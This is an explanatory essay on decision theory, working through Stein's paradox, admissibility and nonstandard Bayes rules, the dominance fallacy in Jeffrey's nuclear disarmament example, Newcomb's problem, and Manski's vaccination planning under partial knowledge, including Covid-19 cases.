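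The analyst also has to decide which hazards to group and how to express them. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, shrinking towards the group average of about 27% gives an estimate below 40%. But if the statistician records the 60% that are domestic, the same method gives an estimate below 60%, which implies that more than 40% are foreign. Similarly, an engineer who records a component's failure rate and another who records its success rate could adjust their estimates of its reliability in opposite directions. The theorem holds for either choice because it only concerns the expected total error across the group.

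### An admissible rule that no prior supports

Reporting a single measurement unadjusted is admissible, but it isn't a Bayes rule for any prior, unlike the admissible rules in the finite theorem.

Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of θ after updating the prior on the measurement. If the prior is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation K, this average is K²/(K² + 1) times the measurement, or half the measurement for K = 1 and 99% of it for K = 10. In general, the estimate shifts from the measurement in the direction where the prior makes measurements more likely. The estimate would always equal the measurement only if the prior made all measurements along an infinite line equally likely, which no probability distribution can do.

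Blyth's method proves the plain measurement admissible by using wider and wider priors. When the prior has standard deviation K, the expected loss of the plain measurement is 1/(K² + 1) higher than the lowest possible. Suppose another rule dominated it. Risks in this problem vary continuously with the state, so the dominating rule would reduce the risk by at least some fixed amount throughout an interval of states. It would then reduce the expected loss by at least that amount times the prior probability of the interval. When K rises from 10 to 100, the probability that θ is between −1 and 1 falls by a factor of ten, from about 0.08 to 0.008, but the largest possible reduction in expected loss falls by a factor of a hundred, from 0.0099 to 0.0001. For a large enough K, the dominating rule would have to reduce the expected loss by more than is possible, so it cannot exist.

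This argument fails for three hazards. The probability that all three values are between −1 and 1 falls by a factor of a thousand, while the largest possible saving still falls by a factor of a hundred, which leaves room for a dominating rule. (With two hazards both fall by a factor of a hundred, and the proof needs a more careful choice of priors.)

### A prior that supports a dominated rule

Statisticians often use the limit of these widening priors anyway, a *flat prior*, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. It is *improper*, meaning its total weight is infinite, but combining it with a measurement through Bayes' theorem still gives an ordinary probability distribution. A rule that minimises expected loss under that distribution is a *generalised Bayes rule*. With a flat prior the distribution is centred on the measurement, so reporting each measurement unchanged is a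 generalised Bayes rule for any number of hazards.

With three or more hazards, the obvious rule is also inadmissible, even though the flat prior gives positive weight to every region of states. When there are finitely many states, the proof that such a prior guarantees admissibility works by comparing expected losses. It does not apply here because the obvious rule and the James–Stein rule both have infinite expected loss under the flat prior. Vassend and colleagues treat the two rules as tied for someone with a flat prior, and suggest choosing the one with the lower risk.

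An agency can avoid the problem by using a proper prior, but it may gain very little. If its prior for each of ten hazards is normal with a standard deviation of 100, its Bayes rule multiplies each measurement by 0.9999. This rule is admissible, but when all the true values are zero its risk is 9.998, while the James–Stein rule's is 2. The James–Stein rule is itself inadmissible. Its factor is negative when S is below k − 2, which reverses the sign of every estimate, and setting the factor to zero then lowers the risk whatever the true values are. Jaynes's complaint that an inadmissible rule can be far better than an admissible one applies here too.

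Stein's effect cannot occur under the conditions of the finite theorem. If the agency's rule for each hazard is admissible on its own, it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state of that hazard positive probability. Multiplying these priors, as if the hazards were independent, produces a joint prior that gives every combination of states positive probability. The rules together minimise expected total loss under this joint prior, so they are jointly admissible. An authority with ten unrelated release decisions can therefore use a separate admissible rule for each, and no joint rule will dominate the combination.

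### Extended admissibility and infinitesimal probabilities

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) restores a general link between admissible rules and Bayes rules by relaxing both definitions. A rule d is *extended admissible* if no other rule improves on it by a fixed margin everywhere, meaning that there is no ε > 0 and no rule e such that R(s, e) ≤ R(s, d) − ε for every state s. Every admissible rule meets this condition, but so do some inadmissible rules, such as reporting ten measurements as they stand. The James–Stein rule can lower the risk by as much as 8, but its improvement approaches zero as the true values grow, and no other rule lowers the risk by a fixed margin everywhere either. With finitely many states, extended admissibility means that no rule strictly dominates d.

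The other change is to allow infinitesimal probabilities. An *infinitesimal* is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Nonstandard analysis makes such numbers rigorous, along with infinite numbers such as their reciprocals. If the standard deviation K of the normal prior is infinite, the total probability is still exactly 1, and every ordinary interval has a positive but infinitesimal share of it, spread almost evenly. This prior can therefore replace the flat prior without being improper. Under it, the expected loss of the plain measurements exceeds the lowest possible by k/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy call a rule *nonstandard Bayes* if, under some prior that may use these numbers, its expected loss is within an infinitesimal of the best that the ordinary rules achieve.

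Their general theorem is that a rule is extended admissible exactly when it is nonstandard Bayes. The competing rules are single rules and finite mixtures of them, and each must have finite risk in every state. The theorem otherwise holds for any set of states, however the risks vary. The proof uses a separating surface, as in the finite case. Nonstandard analysis supplies a list that contains all the ordinary states but can be treated like a finite list.

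Ten plain measurements pass this test, so it doesn't distinguish them from an admissible rule, but a stricter version does. *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves that when mixtures are available, a rule is admissible exactly when it is best among the ordinary rules under a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. This result covers jessicata's counterexample, the forecaster who always gives heads a probability of zero, because every other ordinary forecast has a higher expected loss if the prior probability of heads is infinitesimal.

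Nobody could arrive at an infinitesimal probability by weighing evidence, so these theorems are hard to use for checking a policy against its supporters' beliefs. Duanmu and Roy also prove a theorem that needs only ordinary priors. It requires every rule's risk to vary continuously with the state. It also requires the set of states to be *compact*, which for a list of quantities means that each has a limited range and the set includes its own boundary. Under these conditions, a rule is extended admissible exactly when it is a Bayes rule. The proof moves the probability of each nonstandard state to the ordinary state infinitely close to it. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists, and continuity ensures that the move changes the risks only infinitesimally.

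Suppose the agency knows that a single hazard's true value is between −5 and 5. A Bayes rule never reports a number outside that range, but the plain measurement sometimes falls outside it, so reporting the plain measurement is not a Bayes rule. The theorem then implies that some other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state. One such rule reports −5 or 5, whichever is closer, when the measurement falls outside the range.

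Continuity of the risk matters as well as compactness of the set of states. In an example from Duanmu and Roy, restated here as a safety test, the state is a number t from 0 to 1, and a device fails its test with probability t, except that it is certain to fail when t = 0. The set of states is compact, but the risk jumps at t = 0. An inspector estimates the probability of failure from a single test, under squared error. The rule "always report zero" is admissible, because any rule that ever reports a positive number does worse when the probability of failure is small enough. It isn't a Bayes rule for any ordinary prior, because a Bayes rule here reports an average of the probability of failure, which is positive in every state. It is nonstandard Bayes for an inspector who is certain, before any test, that the probability of failure is infinitesimal.

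## Nuclear disarmament: when the policy changes the odds

Many safety policies change the facts they are meant to deal with, usually because other people respond to them, and dominance reasoning can then give bad advice. This problem doesn't arise in the release decision or the hazard estimates, because a release rule doesn't make a system dangerous and an agency's estimate doesn't change how polluted a site is.

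The philosopher Richard Jeffrey uses nuclear disarmament as an example in "Dominance, and a Fallacy", a section of *The Logic of Decision* (first published in 1965). The argument for disarming begins with the premise that there will be either war or peace. War would be less terrible without nuclear weapons, and peace would be better without them too, partly because there would be no nuclear accidents. Disarming is therefore better in either case, so the nation should disarm.

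### War and peace as states

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example with the utilities below, where higher numbers are better. The nation knows its rival will follow its lead, so either both countries have nuclear weapons or neither does.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns, so it strictly dominates arming. An advocate of deterrence can accept every number in the table and still want to arm, because they think war is much less likely when both sides have nuclear weapons. Suppose they put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. The expected utilities are then

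arm: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10,

disarm: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

Arming is worse in each column but better overall, because it makes the better column much more likely. Titelbaum compares this to Simpson's paradox in statistics. The baseball player David Justice had a higher batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter's was higher over the two years combined, because a larger share of Jeter's attempts came in 1996, when both players hit better.

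The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes Jeffrey's diagnosis that the dominant act is better if we add the premise that the probabilities of war and peace "are the same, no matter which act is performed". If war has probability p either way, arming has an expected utility of −100p and disarming 50 − 100p, so disarming is better by 50 whatever p is. People who disagree about p can therefore still agree to disarm, as long as each of them uses the same p for both acts. Deterrence advocates reject that premise because they think war is less likely if we arm.

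The mistake is easier to see in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so they shouldn't study. This reasoning ignores that studying makes passing more likely.

Disarming can still be the better choice even if it makes war more likely. If the probability of war is a when the nation arms and d when it disarms, arming is better only if −100a is greater than 50 − 100d, or equivalently, if d − a is greater than 0.5. At these utilities, a person who thinks disarming would raise the probability of war from 0.1 to 0.5 believes in a strong deterrent effect but should still disarm, since the expected utilities are −10 for arming and 0 for disarming.

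A supporter of disarmament might also reply, as Jeffrey noted, that nuclear weapons make accidental war more likely even if they deter deliberate attacks. If the two effects cancel out, the missing premise is true and the dominance argument works. Even if they cancel out only partly, disarming has the higher expected utility as long as the risk of accidents raises the deterrence advocate's probability of war under arming from 0.1 to above 0.3. But this is no longer a dominance argument, because it depends on both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities. Other arguments about nuclear weapons also depend on both, including the type in which McMahan (1986) finds a place for the belief that it is better to be "red than dead".

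### Putting the rival's response into the states

War and peace are poor choices for the states of the world because they depend partly on what the nation decides. We can instead define the states by how the rival would respond to each act. Suppose the rival either attacks in any case, attacks only if the nation disarms, or never attacks.

| | Attacks in any case | Attacks only the disarmed | Never attacks |
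|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is still better by 50 in the outer columns, but it is worse by 50 in the middle one, so neither act dominates the other and both are admissible. Arming is a Bayes rule for anyone who gives the middle column a probability of at least one half, and disarming is a Bayes rule for anyone who gives it at most one half.

The deterrence advocate's earlier figures correspond to probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the three columns. The expected utilities are still −10 and −30, but the advocate now needs only one set of probabilities for both acts. The disagreement about deterrence is now about what the rival is like.

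This table omits a fourth response, in which war comes only if the nation arms, for example through an accident or because the rival strikes first out of fear. Arming then yields −100 and disarming 50. Two acts with two possible results always allow four such patterns, and three acts would allow eight. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* uses four states in the same way for a smoker who must decide whether to continue or quit and who may or may not get cancer. The paper numbers these states because they have no everyday names.

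If every pattern is possible, dominance is very hard to establish, because one of the patterns pairs the worst result of one act with the best result of the other. An act can therefore dominate only if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best. Disarming fails this test because its worst result is −50 and the best result of arming is 0. To restore the dominance argument, a supporter of disarmament would have to rule out the pattern in which the rival attacks only the disarmed. Disarming is better in the other three.

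Evidence about the rival's aims and capabilities might exclude it, and game theorists sometimes exclude responses that would be dominated for the opponent. Either way, the argument for disarming then depends on a claim about the rival that people can investigate. The choice of columns in the original table hid this claim.

### Which kind of independence?

Leonard Savage's earlier theory of expected utility required the states to be independent of the acts. Jeffrey thought people might not always be able to find such states. His theory instead weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given* the act, as in the calculation of −10 and −30. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey also wanted to do this without causal concepts.

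"Independent" can mean two things here. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if learning that you will perform the act doesn't change the state's probability, so that P(state | act) = P(state). It is *causally* independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Two theories of rational decision differ over which kind they require, as Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. *Evidential decision theory* requires probabilistic independence, and *causal decision theory* requires causal independence.

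The two theories agree about deterrence, because an advocate of deterrence thinks arming influences the rival and is also evidence of peace. They disagree when an act is evidence of a state it cannot influence. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

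| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. Causal decision theorists accept this dominance argument because your choice can't change whether the predictor has already filled the box. Evidential decision theorists reject it, as Jeffrey rejected the argument for disarmament, because the probabilities of the columns differ between the rows. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

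Many readers of Scientific American (1974) made the evidential objection that the dominance argument assumes probabilistic independence. As with disarmament, redefining the states removes the dominance. If the states are "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 whichever choice you make. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 if the prediction is correct and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 if it is correct and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so neither choice dominates. But a causal decision theorist won't accept these states, because the prediction is already fixed and your choice therefore determines whether it is correct.

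The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, the first group seems to be doing better. Schwarz describes the causal theorist's reply, which is that people who fly business class are also richer on average, but flying business class wouldn't make anyone rich. Those who took one box and found a million in it were in effect choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and took the smaller amount.

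Schwarz also gives an argument for taking both boxes. Imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. The friend would advise you to take both whether the box is full or empty, so you know the advice without hearing it. Evidential decision theory can even recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless you pay $100,000. If you saw the contents, you would take both boxes, which would be a sign that the opaque box was empty. An evidential decision theorist would therefore pay and take one box, for an expected $890,000 instead of $11,000. This seems to me the most awkward consequence of the theory, since the information is free and seeing it wouldn't change what is in the box.

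In a 2020 survey of philosophers reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Jeffrey came to think that taking both was right. In the 1983 edition of his book, he added a requirement that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best assuming you will choose it. Taking one box fails this requirement because, once you are confident that you will take only that box, you are also confident that it contains the million, so taking both looks better.

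Jeffrey later gave up this solution and concluded that "Newcomb problems are not decision problems". He argues in *Decision* that they specify too much. If 99% of people who take one box have a full box, 1% of people who take both do, and 99% of full boxes go to people who take one, then the probability that you will take one box must be exactly one half. In a real decision, that probability should change as you deliberate.

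Causal decision theory has a general method for choosing states, similar to the table of the rival's responses. The philosopher David Lewis defined a *dependency hypothesis* as a full description of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. "Attacks only the disarmed" is a rough dependency hypothesis. A decision-maker assigns each hypothesis a probability that is not conditional on the act, then calculates expected utility as usual.

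These states are causally independent of the act but may not be probabilistically independent of it. Suppose two competitors must each decide whether to cooperate, and neither will learn the other's decision until both have acted. If they think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Schwarz illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects decide separately whether to confess. You serve 5 years if you both confess, 1 year if neither of you does, none if only you confess, and 8 if only your partner does. Confessing is better for you whatever your partner does. But if you are 80% sure that your partner will choose as you do, your expected sentence is 4 years if you confess and 2.4 if you stay silent. An evidential decision theorist would therefore stay silent, while a causal decision theorist would confess.

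The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theorists can recommend becoming the sort of person who takes one box *before* the predictor makes its prediction, because that can influence what goes into the box. A safety policy similarly influences others who can observe it before they decide how to act, so both causal and evidential decision theory would take their response into account.

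### Checking a safety policy for responses

Before relying on a dominance argument for a safety policy, people should ask whether the policy would change how attackers, operators or competitors behave. If it might, each state of the world in the analysis should specify what those people would do under each available policy.

For example, suppose a factory can install a device at no cost that reduces the loss in an accident from 100 to 60. If the states are "accident" and "no accident", installing it weakly dominates leaving it out. But the operators may take less care once they know the device is there. If this raises the probability of an accident from 1% to 2%, the expected loss rises from 1 to 1.2.

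If the operators' response is included, one possible state is that an accident happens only if the device is installed. In that state the loss is 60 with the device and 0 without it, so installing the device no longer dominates. The factory could restore the dominance argument by showing that the device doesn't make accidents more likely, perhaps because the operators can't tell whether it is installed and it doesn't interfere with the machinery. Otherwise the factory has to estimate how much less careful the operators would become. Installing the device lowers the expected loss as long as the probability of an accident stays below about 1.67%.

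## Vaccination rates: discarding options when only a bound is known

When the states describe how the world would respond to each policy, dominance eliminates few policies unless the decision-makers can rule out some of the responses. In *Vaccination with partial knowledge of external effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2010) studied a health planner who can rule some out. The planner must choose what share of a population to vaccinate without knowing how much vaccination protects the people who don't receive it. The planner has seen how many unvaccinated people fell ill at one past vaccination rate, and assumes that vaccinating more people never makes the unvaccinated more likely to fall ill. With this information and assumption, the planner can eliminate some vaccination rates but can't identify the best one.

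### What the planner knows

A vaccine can protect the person who receives it, and it can protect others by slowing the spread of the disease. An ordinary randomised trial measures the first effect well but provides little information about the second, because it only shows how much illness occurs at the trial's vaccination rate. Manski (2014), in *Vaccine Approvals and Mandates Under Uncertainty*, notes an exception for populations made up of isolated groups, such as the Hutterite communities in Canada where researchers ran one such trial. Elsewhere, even unlimited trial data would leave a range of possible illness rates at every other vaccination rate, a problem economists call *partial identification*.

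The following is a simplified version of Manski's problem. Vaccination fully protects the person who receives it. A case of illness costs society 1 and a vaccination costs c, so c = 0.1 means that ten vaccinations cost as much as one case. If a share v of the population is vaccinated and a share p(v) of the unvaccinated then fall ill, the social cost per person is

S(v) = p(v)(1 − v) + cv.

A state is a function p that gives the illness rate among the unvaccinated at every possible vaccination rate. The planner's choice affects how many people fall ill but not which function is true, so the states are independent of the choice, unlike the earlier states "war" and "peace".

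The planner knows that the past vaccination rate r produced an illness rate of q among the unvaccinated, so p(r) = q. The planner also assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that p never rises as v rises. Therefore, p(v) is between q and 1 at vaccination rates below r, and between 0 and q at rates above r.

### Which rates are dominated

Suppose r = 0.4 and q = 0.2, so that one in five unvaccinated people fell ill when 40% of the population was vaccinated. If c = 0.1, vaccinating 40% again would give a total loss of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16.

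Every lower rate costs more. Below r, at least a share q of the unvaccinated fall ill, so for v < r

S(v) ≥ q(1 − v) + cv = q − (q − c)v.

When c is less than q, the right-hand side falls as v rises and equals S(r) at v = r, so the past rate strictly dominates every lower rate. For example, the cost at a rate of 0.2 is at least 0.18.

The past rate r is dominated too. At any rate v above r, at most a share q of the unvaccinated fall ill, so the cost is at most q − (q − c)v, which is less than S(r). The cost of vaccinating half the population is at most 0.15, even if the extra vaccinations protect only the people who receive them.

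When vaccination is more expensive, some high rates can be eliminated instead. The best that a rate above r can do is to eliminate illness completely, and it then still costs cv. If that is more than the known cost of r, the higher rate is dominated. This happens when

v > r + (1 − r)q/c.

With c = 0.1 the right-hand side is 1.6, so the condition eliminates nothing. With c = 0.25 it is 0.88, and vaccinating 90% of the population would cost at least 0.225 even if the disease disappeared, compared with 0.22 for vaccinating 40%. A rate of exactly 0.88 can at best tie with 0.4, so it is weakly dominated.

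The surviving rates are therefore those above 0.4 when c = 0.1 and those below 0.88 when c = 0.25. None of these can be eliminated, because each is uniquely best in some state. When c = 0.1, for example, a rate of 0.7 is best if the illness rate among the unvaccinated stays at 20% until 70% of the population is vaccinated and then drops to zero. Standard models of infectious disease imply a threshold of this kind, called the *herd immunity threshold*, and the planner doesn't know where it is. A lottery over other rates can't eliminate a surviving rate either, because it does worse in the state where that rate is best.

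### What the observation and the assumption each contribute

The planner used one observation, p(0.4) = 0.2, and one assumption, monotonicity. The table shows which vaccination rates remain if the planner has both or only one of them.

| What the planner has | Surviving rates at c = 0.1 | Surviving rates at c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and monotonicity | Above 0.4 | Below 0.88 |
| Observation only | All except 0.4 | Below 0.88 |
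| Monotonicity only | All | All |

Monotonicity alone does not rule out any vaccination rate. If the planner has no data on past illness, any rate could be the one at which the illness rate among the unvaccinated drops from 100% to zero.

The observation is more useful. When c = 0.25, it rules out the high rates by itself, because the argument against them only compares the known cost of a rate of 0.4 with the cost of the vaccinations themselves. When c = 0.1, it rules out only the rate of 0.4, which costs 0.16, while vaccinating everyone certainly costs 0.1. Ruling out the rates below 0.4 also requires monotonicity. Without it, vaccinating 20% of the population might eliminate the disease even though vaccinating 40% did not.

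Monotonicity can also fail in more plausible ways. Manski mentions that vaccines made from weakened live pathogens may infect other people, and that vaccination may favour resistant variants, although researchers think both effects are weak in practice. People may also take fewer precautions once vaccinated, like the factory operators who become careless after the safety device is installed.

Using the observation also requires an assumption, because it comes from a different group of people. Manski (2010) considers it most credible to apply the figure to a new group when the earlier group was a recent cohort of the same population and was vaccinated at random. If the earlier group was smaller, had different social contacts or chose whether to be vaccinated, its illness rate at 40% vaccination may not apply to the planner's population.

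### Choosing among the surviving rates

The planner still has to choose from a wide range of vaccination rates. Manski's 2010 paper uses maximin and minimax regret to make this choice, and both can be worked out directly in the simplified version.

At any vaccination rate above r, the worst case is that the extra vaccinations have no indirect effect, so a share q of the unvaccinated still fall ill. If c is below q, the worst-case cost falls as the rate rises, so the maximin rate is 1. If c is above q, the worst-case cost increases with the rate, so the maximin rate is r. Rates below r have much higher worst-case costs because everyone left unvaccinated might fall ill. The maximin rate is therefore 1 at c = 0.1 and 0.4 at c = 0.25.

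Minimax regret balances two mistakes. The planner may vaccinate too few people, if a slightly higher rate would have eliminated the disease. The regret is then close to q(1 − v), the cost of the illness that remains. Or the planner may vaccinate too many, if a rate just above r would have been enough. The regret is then close to c(v − r), the cost of the unnecessary vaccinations. The two are equal when

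v = (q + cr)/(q + c).

This gives 0.8 when c = 0.1 and about 0.67 when c = 0.25, and for both values of c no other mistake leads to a larger regret. The minimax-regret choice is therefore less sensitive to cost than the maximin choice. As c rises past 0.2, the maximin choice drops from vaccinating everyone to vaccinating 40%, while the minimax-regret choice stays close to 70%.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 |
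|---|---|---|
| Maximin rate | 1 | 0.4 |
| Its worst cost | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Its largest regret | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Minimax-regret rate | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Its worst cost | 0.12 | 0.233 |
| Its largest regret | 0.04 | 0.067 |

At c = 0.25, the minimax-regret planner accepts a worst-case cost about 0.013 higher to cut the largest regret almost in half. That looks like a good trade to anyone who thinks the indirect effect might be large, but dominance can't determine whether it is.

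Minimax regret has a weakness that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option can change the choice between two others, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose c = 0.25 and the planner can only choose between vaccination rates of 0.4 and 0.75. The lower rate costs 0.22 for certain, and the higher one costs between 0.1875 and 0.2375. The largest regrets are 0.0325 for 0.4 and 0.0175 for 0.75, so the planner chooses 0.75. Now add the option of vaccinating nobody, which costs 0.2 if the illness rate among the unvaccinated is 20% at every vaccination rate. In that state the regret of 0.75 is 0.0375, so the planner switches to 0.4. Vaccinating nobody isn't chosen, because its own largest regret is over 0.8. Eliminating dominated options first wouldn't prevent the switch, because vaccinating nobody is the best option in that state and so isn't dominated.

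Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that this creates opportunities to game the process. In the example, an opponent of vaccination could get the lower rate adopted by adding "vaccinate nobody" to the list, whereas maximin chooses 0.4 with or without that option. Manski replies in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* (2025) that violating Chernoff's condition isn't a fault in itself, and that what matters is the effect on welfare. But that doesn't help a planner whose list of options comes from people with an interest in the result.

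Anderson and Zachary also object that minimax methods replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The rate of 0.8 at c = 0.1 does depend on only two extreme scenarios, one where the disease disappears just above 40% vaccination and one where it disappears just above 80%. If the planner decided that illness among the unvaccinated could not begin to fall until 60% of the population was vaccinated, the chosen rate would rise to about 0.87. Manski would presumably answer that the planner needs evidence to exclude the lower thresholds, but the chosen rate is sensitive to that evidence.

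*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) applies the same combination of monotonicity and minimax regret to choosing a drug dose when both the benefits and the side effects can only increase with the dose.

### Mandates and approvals

Authorities can rarely choose any vaccination rate they like. A rate of 0.8 would mean vaccinating a randomly selected 80% of people and leaving the rest unvaccinated, which Manski notes may violate the principle of treating equals equally. The 2014 paper therefore examines two decisions authorities do make, whether to mandate an approved vaccine and whether to approve a new one. It also allows for the possibility that the vaccine fails.

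Suppose the vaccine protects a person with probability λ, and a share d of the population gets vaccinated without a mandate. The planner observes the illness rate q among people who are unprotected, either because they weren't vaccinated or because the vaccine didn't work. Without a mandate, the cost is q(1 − λd) + cd. With a mandate, the cost is x(1 − λ) + c, where x is the unknown illness rate among people who remain unprotected. Monotonicity implies that x is between 0 and q.

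With only two options, ruling one out settles the decision. If c is at most λq, the mandate is at least as good even when it has no indirect effect. If c is above q(1 − λd)/(1 − d), the mandate is worse even when it eliminates the disease. Between these two values, neither option dominates. The two values are equal if the vaccine always works, because a mandate then leaves nobody unprotected and the unknown x no longer matters.

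In Manski's example, the vaccine works 75% of the time, half the population gets vaccinated without a mandate, and 20% of unprotected people fall ill. Let c be the cost of vaccinating one person relative to the harm of one illness. The mandate is best if c is at most 0.15 and not best if c is above 0.25. Between those values, maximin rejects the mandate, while minimax regret accepts it up to c = 0.2. At c = 0.18, the total loss from vaccination and illness is 0.215 without a mandate and between 0.18 and 0.23 with one. Maximin rejects the mandate because 0.23 is more than 0.215. Minimax regret accepts it because mandating could turn out worse than not mandating by at most 0.015, while not mandating could turn out worse by as much as 0.035.

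The minimax-regret cut-off is halfway between the two dominance cut-offs. A planner who expected x to be q/2 and minimised expected cost would use the same cut-off. The maximin cut-off is the one a planner would use if certain that the mandate had no indirect effect.

Better knowledge of the disease narrows the undecided range. Manski suggests running several plausible epidemiological models and using the range of their predictions as the bound on x. If all the models predict an x between 0.05 and 0.15 in the example, the undecided range shrinks from 0.15–0.25 to 0.175–0.225. This only works if the set of models is broad enough to include the truth, but Manski thinks modellers usually choose their assumptions for mathematical convenience, with little understanding of how realistic they are.

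Approving a new vaccine is harder, because many people may remain unvaccinated afterwards. In another of Manski's examples, the vaccine always works, 25% of people fall ill without it, and half the population would take it. Approval is best if c is at most 0.25, and rejection is best if c is above 0.5. Between those values, a planner using maximin rejects the vaccine, while one using minimax regret approves it up to c = 0.375. For simplicity, Manski assumes the planner knows in advance how many people would take the vaccine. Both analyses also assume that people who choose vaccination are no more susceptible or infectious than those who don't.

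The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't make approval decisions this way. Manski criticises it for considering only the health of the person vaccinated, and not the protection of others or the monetary cost. In a 2013 draft, the agency rejected formal decision analysis because assigning numerical weights to benefits and risks involves judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". That is a fair worry about c, which has to combine money, side effects and illness on one scale. But the dominance conditions don't always require people to agree on c. In the mandate example, someone who puts c at 0.05 and someone who puts it at 0.14 would both choose a mandate. Only a disagreement that reaches into the range between 0.15 and 0.25 could affect the decision.

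Manski published a further analysis of mandates in 2017. The corresponding chapter of the 2025 book, *Vaccination with Unknown Indirect Effects*, begins with a population of identical people and then extends the method to people who differ.

### Covid-19

Past illness, which the earlier analyses treat as known, was not known during the Covid-19 pandemic. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, reports bounds that he and the economist Francesca Molinari calculated on the share of people infected by 24 April 2020. Most people had not been tested, and the tests missed many infections. They assumed that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people, and they bounded the accuracy of the tests. The resulting ranges were 0.4% to 52.5% in Illinois, 1.7% to 61.8% in New York and 0.6% to 47.1% in Italy.

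With this kind of uncertainty, dominance may no longer rule out any of the options it eliminated in the simplified problem. For example, if the planner knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.4, and c = 0.25, no vaccination rate can be eliminated. Low rates cannot be ruled out because q might be 0.1, in which case vaccination costs more than the illness it directly prevents. But q might also be 0.4, in which case eliminating the disease would be worth the cost of vaccinating everyone, so high rates cannot be ruled out either. In some other decision problems, every rule is admissible even with good data.

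Manski also criticises an influential March 2020 report by Imperial College London's Covid-19 team, which recommended suppressing the epidemic but considered only the effects on the healthcare system. Leaving out a cost can make one option appear to dominate the others when it does not. In the vaccination problem, setting the cost of vaccination, c, to zero makes vaccinating everyone dominate every other rate.

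Manski recommends *adaptive diversification*, which means randomly assigning different people or places to different policies and adjusting the shares as evidence comes in. Diversification limits the damage from any one mistake and produces new observations. In the simplified problem with c = 0.1, suppose the planner learns from a separate, similar population that 5% of the unvaccinated fall ill when 70% are vaccinated. The total loss at that rate is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.085, which is less than the loss from vaccinations alone at any rate above 0.85. The planner can therefore discard rates above 0.85, which narrows the remaining range from 0.4–1 to 0.4–0.85. If people travel between the two populations, though, the illness rate in each depends partly on the vaccination rate in the other, so the observation is less informative.

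*Vaccination Planning Under Uncertainty, With Application to Covid-19* (Manski, 2021) adds several unknowns that existed by the time vaccines arrived: how many people were still susceptible, how well the vaccine prevented illness, how well it prevented transmission, and how risky it was. The paper separates the two kinds of protection because preventing transmission takes a stronger immune response than preventing illness.

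For simplicity, the paper assumes that infection spreads until the share of people who can't transmit the disease reaches the herd immunity threshold, and then stops at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 70%, 80% of people are susceptible, and half the population receives a vaccine that prevents illness 90% of the time. If the vaccine also prevents transmission 90% of the time, 56% of the population initially can't transmit the disease (the 20% who are already immune plus 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%), so another 14% fall ill before the threshold is reached. If it prevents transmission only 30% of the time, 38% fall ill. A planner who was unsure only about transmission would already face a range of 14% to 38%.

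With so many unknowns, Manski could no longer solve for the maximin and minimax-regret policies algebraically, so he developed algorithms to compute them. The algorithms also work for a planner who is willing to assign probabilities.

### Dominance in Manski's later work

*Credible Planning under Uncertainty* accepts dominance as a principle but gives it a small practical role, because it is often hard to determine which options are undominated. Planners therefore commonly apply a criterion such as minimax regret to all available options, without first eliminating the dominated ones.

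This shortcut is safe when the criterion selects a single option, because any option that dominated it would have no higher regret in any state and so would have been selected too. When options tie, the criterion may select a dominated one. In the version of the release decision where a dangerous system has already done 30 worth of harm, "always hold" and destroying the system both have a worst case of 30, so maximin ranks them equally even though "always hold" dominates. Checking only the tied options for dominance avoids this mistake and is much easier than checking every option.

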